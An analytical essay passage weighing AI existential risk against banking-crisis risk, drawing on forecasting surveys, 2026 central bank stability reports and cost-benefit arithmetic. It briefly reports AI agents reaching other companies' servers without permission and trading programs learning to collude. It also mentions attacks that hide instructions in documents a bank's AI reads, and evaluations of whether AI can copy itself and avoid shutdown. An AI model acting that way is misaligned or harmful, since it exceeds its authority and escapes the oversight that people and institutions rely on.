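More discussion does not seem to settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but neither group changed its estimate much. One of their best questions was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only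 about one point.

If their disagreement were mainly about the next few years, the right question should have resolved more of it. They seem to disagree mostly about how the world works in general, such as whether institutions usually cope and whether great intelligence brings great power. Nielsen rejects the common explanation that each side is following its own interests. He observes that many of the worried people have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and that the sceptics also want to stay alive.

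The wording of survey questions affects researchers' answers more than it should. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet the median answer was 5 per cent for the first question and 10 per cent for the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, gives a larger example, a gap of more than 69 years between researchers' dates for human-level machine intelligence and for the full automation of labour, although the two ideas are very similar.

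Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the surveys replied that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method. A deeper problem is that knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how governments and armies would respond to it, and even a perfect sample of AI researchers would not solve that.

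In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached it in July 2025, so both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters did so by more. This is a reason to give less weight to the lowest estimates of risk where they depend on slow progress. It doesn't show that the higher estimates are right, because an AI that is good at mathematics isn't necessarily dangerous.

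Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because neither past cases nor an accepted theory supports them. This is a strong objection to treating 3 per cent as a measured failure rate, but a weaker one to using a range. No survey here shows agreement that the risk is zero or that catastrophe is likely. A comparison of AI with finance can use figures from well under 1 per cent to 10 per cent or more, provided that it shows how much the result changes across that range.

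A low forecast may also depend on people taking the danger seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some members expected early disasters to prompt protective laws before anything worse happened. Readers of Hanania's article made the same point. If forecasters expect little harm because they expect regulation, their forecasts are not an argument against regulating. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

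## How AI and the financial system now endanger each other

Financial stability authorities no longer treat AI and the financial system as separate threats. The argument for dealing with finance before AI depends on that separation, which was its fifth premise. In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England each published a regular review of risks to the financial system, and each gave AI a prominent place.

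The Fed published its findings first, on 13 November. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked 23 people at banks, funds and similar firms which risks worried them, and 87 per cent named AI, up from 50 per cent in the spring. They mentioned cyberattacks, complicated AI financing, and the chance that disappointing AI profits would drag down the whole stock market (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). The survey is small, and the spring round had only 20 contacts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, so the rise was from 10 people to 20. The survey is a good guide to what professionals worry about, but not to how likely a crash is.

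AI could damage finance through debt, automated trading and cyberattacks. Finance could in turn make AI more dangerous by pushing developers to work faster than they safely can.

### Borrowing to build data centres

In 2026 most hyperscalers, the few companies that run vast data centres, spent more on AI than their businesses brought in, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. They borrowed much of the difference. The Fed found that debt issued to pay for advanced computing rose from $130 billion in 2023 to more than $680 billion in the first ten months of 2026 (Habertürk, *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi*, 2026). Such debt now makes up about 31 per cent of investment-grade (relatively safe) borrowing by companies outside finance. The Bank of England's comparable figure is about 8 per cent (Morningstar, *BOE Warns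 Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026), partly because it counts only bonds from the hyperscalers.

A hyperscaler can also support a large debt without borrowing. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler signs a long lease for it. The lenders rely on the hyperscaler's rent, but under US accounting rules the lease does not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet until the building is in use. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 per cent of the joint venture behind it, which kept the full debt off Meta's books. Companies also promise to make up the difference if buildings or chips turn out to be worth less than expected.

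The ECB put these off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion for eight companies, and the Fed put them at more than $3 trillion for seven. Neither figure is a forecast of losses. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, described the $3 trillion as a maximum in a speech on 16 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. He added that companies usually report such commitments before discounting, so a dollar due in ten years counts as a full dollar, though at a 5 per cent interest rate it is worth 61 cents today. The companies will also receive computing power for most of the money, which will be useful if they still want it.

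Companies that sell that computing power also finance some of the demand for it, which Barr and the ECB call circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI start-up, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker can report $10 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit, although nobody outside the two firms has paid for anything. Both firms do well if the start-up later finds enough customers, but otherwise the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

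Barr counted more than $100 billion of such investments by hyperscalers and chipmakers, a small sum for them but critical for the start-ups. These links can also make profits look better. Lichtenberg notes that Alphabet and Amazon have reported income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. If Anthropic's value fell, their reported profits would fall too. The Fed thinks these links could help in a downturn, because the largest firms can absorb losses that would ruin a small one. But it also thinks those firms could be exposed to far larger losses than their balance sheets show.

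### From falling shares to falling bonds

When a company pays for its expansion by selling shares, its shareholders bear most of the loss if the expansion fails. If it borrows the money, losses can also fall on lenders who thought they had made a safer investment. The ECB warned that a change in investors' mood could now spread losses from share markets to bond markets, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

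Suppose investors decide that AI will earn much less than they had hoped, and the shares of AI companies fall by half. Start-ups that pay their bills by selling new shares raise less money, and some stop paying for the data centres they rent. The data centres' owners borrowed against that rent, so they may default on their loans unless a hyperscaler has guaranteed the rent. If one has, it must now cover a cost it had kept off its balance sheet. Its credit rating may then fall, and investors will want a higher interest rate to hold any of its bonds.

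Bondholders can lose a lot at this stage even if nobody defaults. A ten-year bond that pays 5 per cent a year is worth its face value of $100 as long as investors want a 5 per cent return. If they start to want 7 per cent, its price falls to about $86, and a bondholder who has to sell loses about 14 per cent.

If a borrower defaults, lenders may be able to seize its chips. But chips lose value quickly, and Realtid reports that the ECB is concerned the debts will outlast the useful lives of many of them. The chips would also be hardest to sell after an AI bust.

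The losses could then reach investors who had little to do with AI. American technology and AI companies make up 16 to 26 per cent of the shares that non-bank financial firms hold, according to Realtid. Hedge funds also buy shares with borrowed money, and a steep fall could force them to sell whatever they own, much as banks did in 2008. Markets already show slight signs of this strain. Investors want more interest from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same credit rating, and the ECB thinks this may be because investors find the ratings too generous. iAfrica reports that companies have shelved some planned bond sales since a recent fall in the market.

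### Why a bust might stay contained

The main share indices fell by about 4 to 6 per cent in three months as investors grew nervous about AI, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank of England judged in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that little of this trouble had spread between markets and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

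Banks are also in better shape than they were in 2007. Barr said he was "less concerned about direct losses" because debt behind the boom was still limited, and he called the capital of large American banks a "bulwark". Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, wrote in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that a fall in AI assets alone would not materially hurt euro area banks. These banks had promised about €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*, and the companies had not yet drawn €11 billion of it. The largest American banks are more exposed. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) puts their exposure at nearly $1 trillion, but this includes lending to electricity companies and to some of the world's most profitable firms.

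The form of the debt may help too. Unlike the overnight lenders of 2008, the owner of a ten-year bond has to wait for repayment or sell the bond to another investor, and neither takes cash out of the company that issued it. The danger is greater in funds whose investors can withdraw at short notice. Vujčić warned that banks could still suffer through their links with such firms.

None of this guarantees that a bust would be mild. The effects of a 6 per cent fall in shares are a poor guide to those of a 40 per cent fall. Central bankers can also misjudge how far trouble will spread, as Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, did in March 2007 when he told Congress that the problems in subprime mortgages seemed likely to be contained. On the day it published its warning, the Bank of England also announced plans to lower British lenders' capital requirements. According to Business Standard's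 *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), the change is expected to free about £100 billion for lending. The banks may well have more capital than they need, but that capital is the main reason to think they would survive a bust.

### Programs that trade with one another

The best-known accident in automated trading happened on 6 May 2010. According to the two American regulators who investigated it, a fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold an investment for seconds or less, bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.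 This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster.

The share prices of many companies then collapsed, and some large firms briefly traded at a cent a share. The futures exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return, and most share prices were back at sensible levels within about 20 minutes. The programs didn't need to be intelligent to cause this Flash Crash. Each did roughly what its owner wanted, and the crash came from how they reacted to one another. American exchanges have since started automatically pausing trading in individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly, so an exact repeat is unlikely.

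Barr thinks AI could revive the problem in two ways. If many traders rely on similar models, they may all buy or sell at once. Self-learning programs might also discover how to manipulate prices or collude without anyone telling them to, according to TNOnline's *Fed* (2026).

Research supports the second worry more clearly than the first. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several programs had some information about an asset's true value and learned to trade on it by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively than real competitors would and made larger profits. In some conditions, each program learned that aggressive trading provoked the others to retaliate. In others, the programs all made the same mistake of permanently abandoning aggressive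 strategies after a few unlucky results. Such behavior is hard to address under competition law, which usually requires an agreement. But the programs were simple and learned in a stable, artificial market. Collusion would also cheat other investors without necessarily causing a crash.

The evidence on copying is more encouraging. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Fed economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with language models instead of people. Each participant gets a private clue about what an asset is worth and sees how earlier participants traded. People often ignore their clue and follow the crowd. The models did so less, although they could be led to herd when their instructions stressed profit. But models in a real market can trade alike without copying one another, because a thousand funds that ask the same model about the same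 news may all get the same wrong answer.

AI could also speed up an ordinary bank run. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023, before depositors had AI agents to manage their savings. Barr fears that such agents could spot a sign of weakness at once and overwhelm the usual safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The danger is greatest at banks with many large uninsured deposits, as Silicon Valley Bank had.

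### Cyberattacks on banks

Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, has called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026) is a special feature on the subject in the ECB's review.

An attacker has to choose a target, find a flaw in its software and work out how to exploit it. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026) reports the ECB's view that AI agents can help with each step, so attackers are increasingly limited by money rather than expertise. Banks can use AI to find the same flaws first, but a flaw remains dangerous until the bank has tested and installed a repair, which it must do without interrupting payments. Attackers can also study a published repair to learn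 what it fixes, then attack banks that have been slow to install it. The best models are expensive, and some banks may not have access to them. Attackers can also target a bank's own AI, for example by hiding instructions in a document it will read.

CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most of these attacks had little impact. About a fifth of incidents began with outside providers, such as the companies that run banks' computer systems.

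Sharing a technology provider makes each bank safer but makes it more likely that many banks will have outages at the same time. Suppose ten banks run their own systems, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious outage on a given day of a crisis. If the outages are independent, there is practically no chance that all ten banks will have one on the same day. If all ten move to one provider with a 1 per cent chance of an outage, each bank's risk falls by four-fifths, but there is now a 1 in 100 chance that none of them can make a payment.

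A long outage could become a financial crisis even if no money were missing. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* describes how a cyberattack could lead to runs and forced sales, especially if banks had no alternative provider. Deposit insurance is less helpful than in an ordinary run, since it protects deposits but doesn't let customers spend them while the bank's computers are down. The ECB wants customers to keep "sufficient cash" for that reason.

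An attack might not need a human attacker. The Bank of England cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, and Barr mentioned rogue agents among the dangers to banks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no financial goal, but they reached other companies' servers without permission, and banks depend on software companies too. For now, concern about a serious attack on a shared provider is based on what AI can plausibly do, since the ECB has recorded no wave of damaging attacks.

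### What investors ask of AI developers

A company that has signed leases for data centres has to pay for them whether or not it has a product to sell. Suppose a developer owes $12 billion a year for computing power and finds a fault in its new model that would take three months to fix. It would owe $3 billion during the delay and might also lose customers. If it releases the model anyway and something goes wrong, other people may bear much of the harm, which creates moral hazard similar to that created by bank rescues.

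Investors can add to this pressure. OpenAI's board was designed to resist them, since it belonged to a non-profit with no duty to make money for anyone. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors pressed for his return, and nearly all the staff, many of whom were soon due to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The episode shows how hard it can be for a board to act against people with a lot of money at stake. It does not show that investors made OpenAI careless, because the board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid, rather than of any particular breach of safety. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank put pressure on OpenAI more directly, reserving the right to halve a planned $40 billion investment if the company did not restructure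 as a more conventional business by the end of the year.

Share listings give public investors this influence too. Realtid reports that ECB staff expected companies to raise about $212 billion from American listings in 2026, up from $44 billion the year before. SpaceX listed in June, and Anthropic was due to start trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. If O'Reilly is right about how share prices affected General Electric and other companies, an AI company's share price could also make it reluctant to delay a profitable product.

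Anthropic has some protection as a public benefit corporation, because American law requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this, and they may prefer profit. A stock market listing can also help safety. The company has to disclose serious risks to investors, who may sue if it hides them, and the money it raises from shares, unlike a loan, doesn't have to be repaid on a fixed date. Investors may also punish a developer whose model breaks into a bank.

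Nobody can observe how an AI company would have behaved with more patient owners, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate. In a crash, its direction is also uncertain. A developer that runs out of money might postpone its next model, which would give everyone more time. It might also first lay off the people who test its models, because they bring in no revenue.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

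In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk leads to one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by an AI far more intelligent than people. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller, connected harms, including manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption. Each harm leaves society less able to cope with the next, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

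The channels between AI and finance do not all fit the same category.

| Channel | When it is most dangerous | Kind of AI risk it could add to |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | When AI earns less than investors expected | Accumulative |
| Trading | When many traders use similar models | Accumulative, though each crash may be brief |
| Cyberattack | When AI is good at hacking and banks share providers | Accumulative |
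| Investor pressure | When developers need money and rivals are close | Either |

The first three resemble the accumulative kind because they could combine. The Bank of England expects higher government debt to leave states less able to respond to shocks, and it sees a growing risk that several weaknesses will cause harm at once. An attack on a shared provider during a slump in AI shares would be harder to deal with than either alone. But the Bank is worried about a damaged economy, which is much less severe than a permanent collapse.

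For the accumulative hypothesis to hold, damage would also have to build up faster than people repair it. The history of finance offers some evidence against this. Banks hold more capital because of the 2008 crisis, exchanges changed their rules after the Flash Crash, and most of the political effects that Funke and colleagues measured faded within ten years. The channels also don't always get worse together. A debt crisis is most likely if AI disappoints, while cyberattacks become more dangerous as AI improves. Both could happen if cheap rival models were good enough to ruin the leading companies and to help criminals, and the ECB lists cheaper models among the threats to share prices. Still, nobody has identified a threshold beyond which these harms could not be reversed.

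Investor pressure is different because it could lead to either kind of catastrophe. It might push companies into many careless but minor releases, or lead one company to skip the test that would have revealed an uncontrollable system. In the second case, finance would be an existential risk factor in Ord's sense, and reforming it could reduce the risk from AI.

The fifth premise is therefore hard to defend. A government that tried to deal with finance first would soon have to decide how much AI companies may borrow and which AI systems banks may rely on. The risks overlap only partly, though. Better rules for banks would not stop a cult from using AI to design a virus, and investors in a perfectly controlled AI could still end up with debts they can't repay.

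## Comparing expected losses for people alive today

Economists mostly measure banking crises in lost output, but people's greatest fear about advanced AI is death. We can compare the two expected losses in dollars because governments already put a dollar value on both lost output and the risk of death. This lets us calculate how likely AI would have to be to kill everyone for its expected loss to match that of banking crises. The calculation below leaves out future generations.

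### How regulators price a banking crisis

The standard method comes from *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010), by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree on international rules for banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Committee wanted to know whether stricter rules would be worth their cost.

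It first estimated how often crises happen. By one count, there were 34 in the Committee's member countries over 25 years, and by another, which used a different definition, there were 24. These and similar counts imply that a country has a 3.6 to 5.2 per cent chance of a crisis in any given year. The average is about 4.5 per cent, or one crisis every 22 years.

The cost depends mainly on whether the economy ever returns to its old growth path. In studies that assume it does, the median loss adds up to 19 per cent of one year's GDP. In studies that allow for permanent damage, the median is 158 per cent. The median across all comparable studies is 63 per cent. Multiplying each cost by the 4.5 per cent chance gives the expected loss:

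- low: 4.5% × 19% = 0.9% of GDP a year
- middle: 4.5% × 63% = 2.8% of GDP a year
- high: 4.5% × 158% = 7.1% of GDP a year

If income per person is $90,000, roughly the American level, the middle figure comes to about $2,550 a year. This is an average, since most years cost nothing and a crisis costs about $57,000 per person, spread over many years.

The Committee put less weight on the high case because the longer an economy stays below its old path, the more likely it is that something other than the banks is responsible. The middle case fits the American experience after 2007 fairly well. Atkinson and colleagues put the lost output at 40 to 90 per cent of a year's GDP, while Barnichon and colleagues estimated a loss of $70,000 per person, about 140 per cent of a year's GDP. Economies may also grow unsustainably fast before a crisis, which would exaggerate the later loss. But the studies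 cover crises in which governments intervened heavily, and the losses would probably have been larger without that help.

Stricter capital rules could make the expected loss much smaller. The Committee's models relate the chance of a crisis to banks' capital as a share of their assets, with risky assets counting for more than safe ones. When this share is 7 per cent, about the historical average, the estimated chance of a crisis is 4.6 per cent a year. At 8 per cent it is 3.0 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is 1.4 per cent. Raising the share from 7 to 8 per cent would therefore save about 1 per cent of GDP a year in the middle case. It would also make loans slightly more expensive, which the Committee expected to reduce output by 0.09 per cent.

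The Committee then adopted the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital, keep enough liquid assets to get through a month of stress, and rely less on short-term funding. If these rules have cut the yearly chance of a crisis to 1.4 per cent, the expected loss in the middle case has fallen from 2.8 per cent of GDP to about 0.9 per cent. But that reduction is a forecast from models, and it will be hard to check. A country with a 4.5 per cent chance of a crisis each year still has a 63 per cent chance of avoiding one for a decade, compared with 87 per cent if the yearly chance is 1.4 per cent, so a decade without a crisis is only weak evidence that the rules worked. The Committee also warned that risk could move to lenders the rules don't cover.

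### What a small cut in the risk of death is worth

Governments compare money with deaths by using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year less for a job with an annual risk of death that is 1 in 10,000 lower, then on average one fewer of them dies each year, and together they give up $10 million. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which does not imply that any of them would accept certain death for that amount.

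Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from their behavior. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on the extra pay for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. Spending on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets also provides evidence.

The value of a statistical life rises with prices and incomes. Under its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), the US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Any single figure is very uncertain. For 2021, the department used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Jones, uses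 the round figure of $10 million.

The same price applies to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because each person's risk of death from it equals the chance that it happens. If the chance of extinction this year is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per person.

### The break-even probability

We can now find the yearly probability of AI extinction, *p*, at which the two expected losses are equal:

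- banking crises: 4.5% × 63% × $90,000 ≈ $2,550 per person a year
- extinction: *p* × $10,000,000 per person a year
- break-even: *p* = 2,550 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.000255, or about 1 in 4,000

On these figures, AI is the greater threat to people alive today if its chance of killing everyone is more than 1 in 4,000 each year. That annual chance adds up to about 2 per cent over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100.

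Deaths during financial crises barely affect this result for the United States. The disputed estimate of 4,750 extra American suicides after 2007, valued at $10 million each, comes to about $160 per American. Multiplying that by the 4.5 per cent chance of a crisis gives an expected loss of $7 a year.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3 per cent. Spread evenly over 78 years, the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,500 a year, which is an expected loss of about $490 per person a year. The experts' figure is 1 in 2,600 a year, or about $3,850. If the superforecasters are right, the expected loss from finance is five times that from AI. If the experts are right, the expected loss from AI is one and a half times that from finance.

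The next table shows how the break-even changes with the inputs. The last two columns show which threat has the larger expected loss at each group's estimate.

| Inputs changed | Break-even per year | Total by 2100 | Superforecasters (0.38%) | Experts (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,900 | 2.0% | Finance | AI |
| A crisis costs 19% of GDP | 1 in 13,000 | 0.6% | Finance | AI |
| A crisis costs 158% of GDP | 1 in 1,600 | 5.0% | Finance | Finance |
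| Chance of a crisis is 1.4% a year | 1 in 12,600 | 0.6% | Finance | AI |
| $14.2 million per life | 1 in 5,600 | 1.4% | Finance | AI |
| $5 million per life | 1 in 2,000 | 4.0% | Finance | Finance |
| Crisis costs 158%; $5 million per life | 1 in 780 | 10% | Finance | Finance |
| Crisis costs 19%; chance 1.4%; $14.2 million per life | 1 in 59,000 | 0.13% | AI | AI |

The superforecasters' ranking is fairly robust. No single change in the table reverses it, although it does reverse if crises both cost less (19 per cent of GDP) and happen less often (1.4 per cent a year), even at $10 million per life. The experts' ranking is less robust, since it reverses if crises do lasting damage or if a life is valued at half as much.

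A better estimate of the losses from banking crises would be unlikely to change the answer for people with stronger views about AI. If we treat the two estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial project as chances of extinction, the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is below every break-even in the table, and the worried group's 20 per cent is above every one.

Spreading the risk evenly over the century is crude. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. That is about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. If progress is slow, the chance by 2030 is 0.08 per cent, or about 0.02 per cent a year.

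These figures also allow a comparison that doesn't involve extinction. If a tenth of humanity dies, the average loss per person is a tenth of $10 million, or $1 million. So if AI progresses rapidly, the expected loss over the next few years is at least $2,000 per person a year, which is close to the $2,550 for banking crises. If it progresses slowly, the expected loss is at least $180. Which threat is greater today may depend largely on how fast AI improves between now and 2030.

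### How much it would be worth spending

Jones asks how much people should pay to reduce the risk from AI if they care only about their own lives. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of American GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, which he estimates killed about 0.3 per cent of those it threatened. In response, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting economic activity, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

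Paying to reduce a risk makes sense only if the money works, so Jones's model includes a formula for the risk that remains after people spend an amount *x*:

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of it that spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. In his main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best amount is 8.3 per cent of GDP.

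The model also implies that it is best to spend nothing if the risk is small enough. Jones values the rest of an average American's life, ten years from now, at about 120 years of consumption, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of losing it is worth 1.2 years of consumption. Spending can remove half of that risk, which is worth 0.6 years. He multiplies this by the effectiveness of spending, which is 0.5 for each of the ten years, or 5 in total. The result is 3, and spending is worthwhile whenever it is above 1. If everything else stays the same, it falls below 1 once the risk over the decade is less than about a third of 1 per cent.

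The 2022 forecasters would again disagree under this rule. If their estimates are spread evenly over time, the superforecasters' is about 0.05 per cent per decade, so they should spend nothing, while the experts' is about 0.38 per cent per decade, so they should spend something.

Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs because nobody knows the right ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

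The simulations show how sensitive the answer is to its inputs, but they are not separate evidence that the risk is large. Jones drew the risk from a range of 0 to 2 per cent over roughly the next decade, so the average was 1 per cent, about 20 times the superforecasters' estimate and more than twice the experts'. Jones also assumed the figures for how well spending works.

A second economic model gives an even larger figure. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find that even if the probability of doom is only 1 per cent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year, for ever. Unlike Jones, they compare a risky future with one in which AI is certain to bring abundance, so their figure is the most that complete safety could be worth, and real spending would probably buy much less safety than that.

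### The case without future generations

Some philosophers want to prevent extinction mainly because extinction would rule out an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because many voters reject its premise and because, if taken seriously, it would justify huge sacrifices for tiny cuts in risk. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

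They imagine the United States spending $400 billion over a decade to reduce the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher bar than a tenth of humanity, and they assume that the package makes one less likely by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. With a world population of just under 9 billion, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
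2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, a discount rate of 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though Shulman and Thornley chose conservative figures. They actually expect the package to reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. None of these totals includes lives saved in other countries.

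The assumed cut in risk is the weak step. Shulman and Thornley imagine the many ways the next decade could go and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, but they have no data to check this modest-sounding claim against. On the cautious figures, the package would fail the test for Americans alive today if it cut risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

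Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the same cautious figures, that part would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. Their case for some spending on AI is much easier to accept than Jones's case for spending several per cent of GDP, because it requires only a small reduction in risk from a small budget.

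Stricter capital rules for banks also pass a cost-benefit test. The Basel Committee expected the benefits of raising capital ratios from 7 to 8 per cent to be roughly ten times the costs. A government that followed cost-benefit analysis would therefore have reason to act on both the financial and AI threats, whichever has the larger expected loss.

### Where the comparison is weakest

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, and it gives unrealistic results for large ones. At $10 million per life, you should pay $5 million to avoid a 50 per cent chance of death, which few people could do. The break-even risk of 1 in 4,000 a year largely avoids this problem because it is fairly close to the risks that researchers study. The problem is greater for Jones. In his main case, society would spend 15.8 per cent of GDP, but this rises to 40 per cent in a simplified version of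 his model, which ignores that giving up income hurts more as people give up more of it and that each extra dollar spent achieves less.

Extinction is also different from many separate deaths. The amount you would pay for a safer car is a poor guide to what you would pay to stop your children, your friends and everyone else from dying with you. Leaving out this difference probably understates the loss from extinction. But the estimate for banking crises also leaves out risk aversion. The Basel Committee noted that a risk-averse society would pay more than the expected loss to insure itself against a crisis.

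This calculation uses American incomes. If people everywhere value their lives at the same multiple of their income, the break-even is the same in every country, because a lower income reduces the expected loss and the value of a life in the same proportion. Someone who earns $2,000 a year would expect to lose $57 a year to banking crises, and the value of their statistical life would be about $220,000. But adding up losses across countries in this way would count one American life as much as the lives of 45 people who earn $2,000 a year, which most people find repugnant.

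Valuing every life at $10 million avoids that, but then the break-even for the person on $2,000 is about 1 in 176,000 a year, or 0.04 per cent by 2100, and even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent would make AI much the greater threat. But $57 matters much more to someone on $2,000 than to someone on $90,000, so it is fairer to compare the two threats within each country, as shares of what people there have. The Basel Committee found that crises are about as frequent in emerging economies as in rich ones and, if anything, cost somewhat less relative to GDP. However, GDP doesn't count deaths, such as those of the tens of thousands of African infants that Friedman and Schady expected to die in the slowdown of 2009.

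Averages also don't show how losses are distributed within a country. In a crisis that cuts national income by 5 per cent, everyone might lose 5 per cent of their income, or a tenth of the population might lose half of theirs while the rest lose nothing. In Jones's model, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose income has halved, so the concentrated loss does almost twice as much harm. If all crises were like that, the break-even would rise to about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 4 per cent by 2100, and finance would be the greater threat even on the experts' estimate of 3 per cent. Losses from extinction would be more equal, although the young would lose more years than the old.

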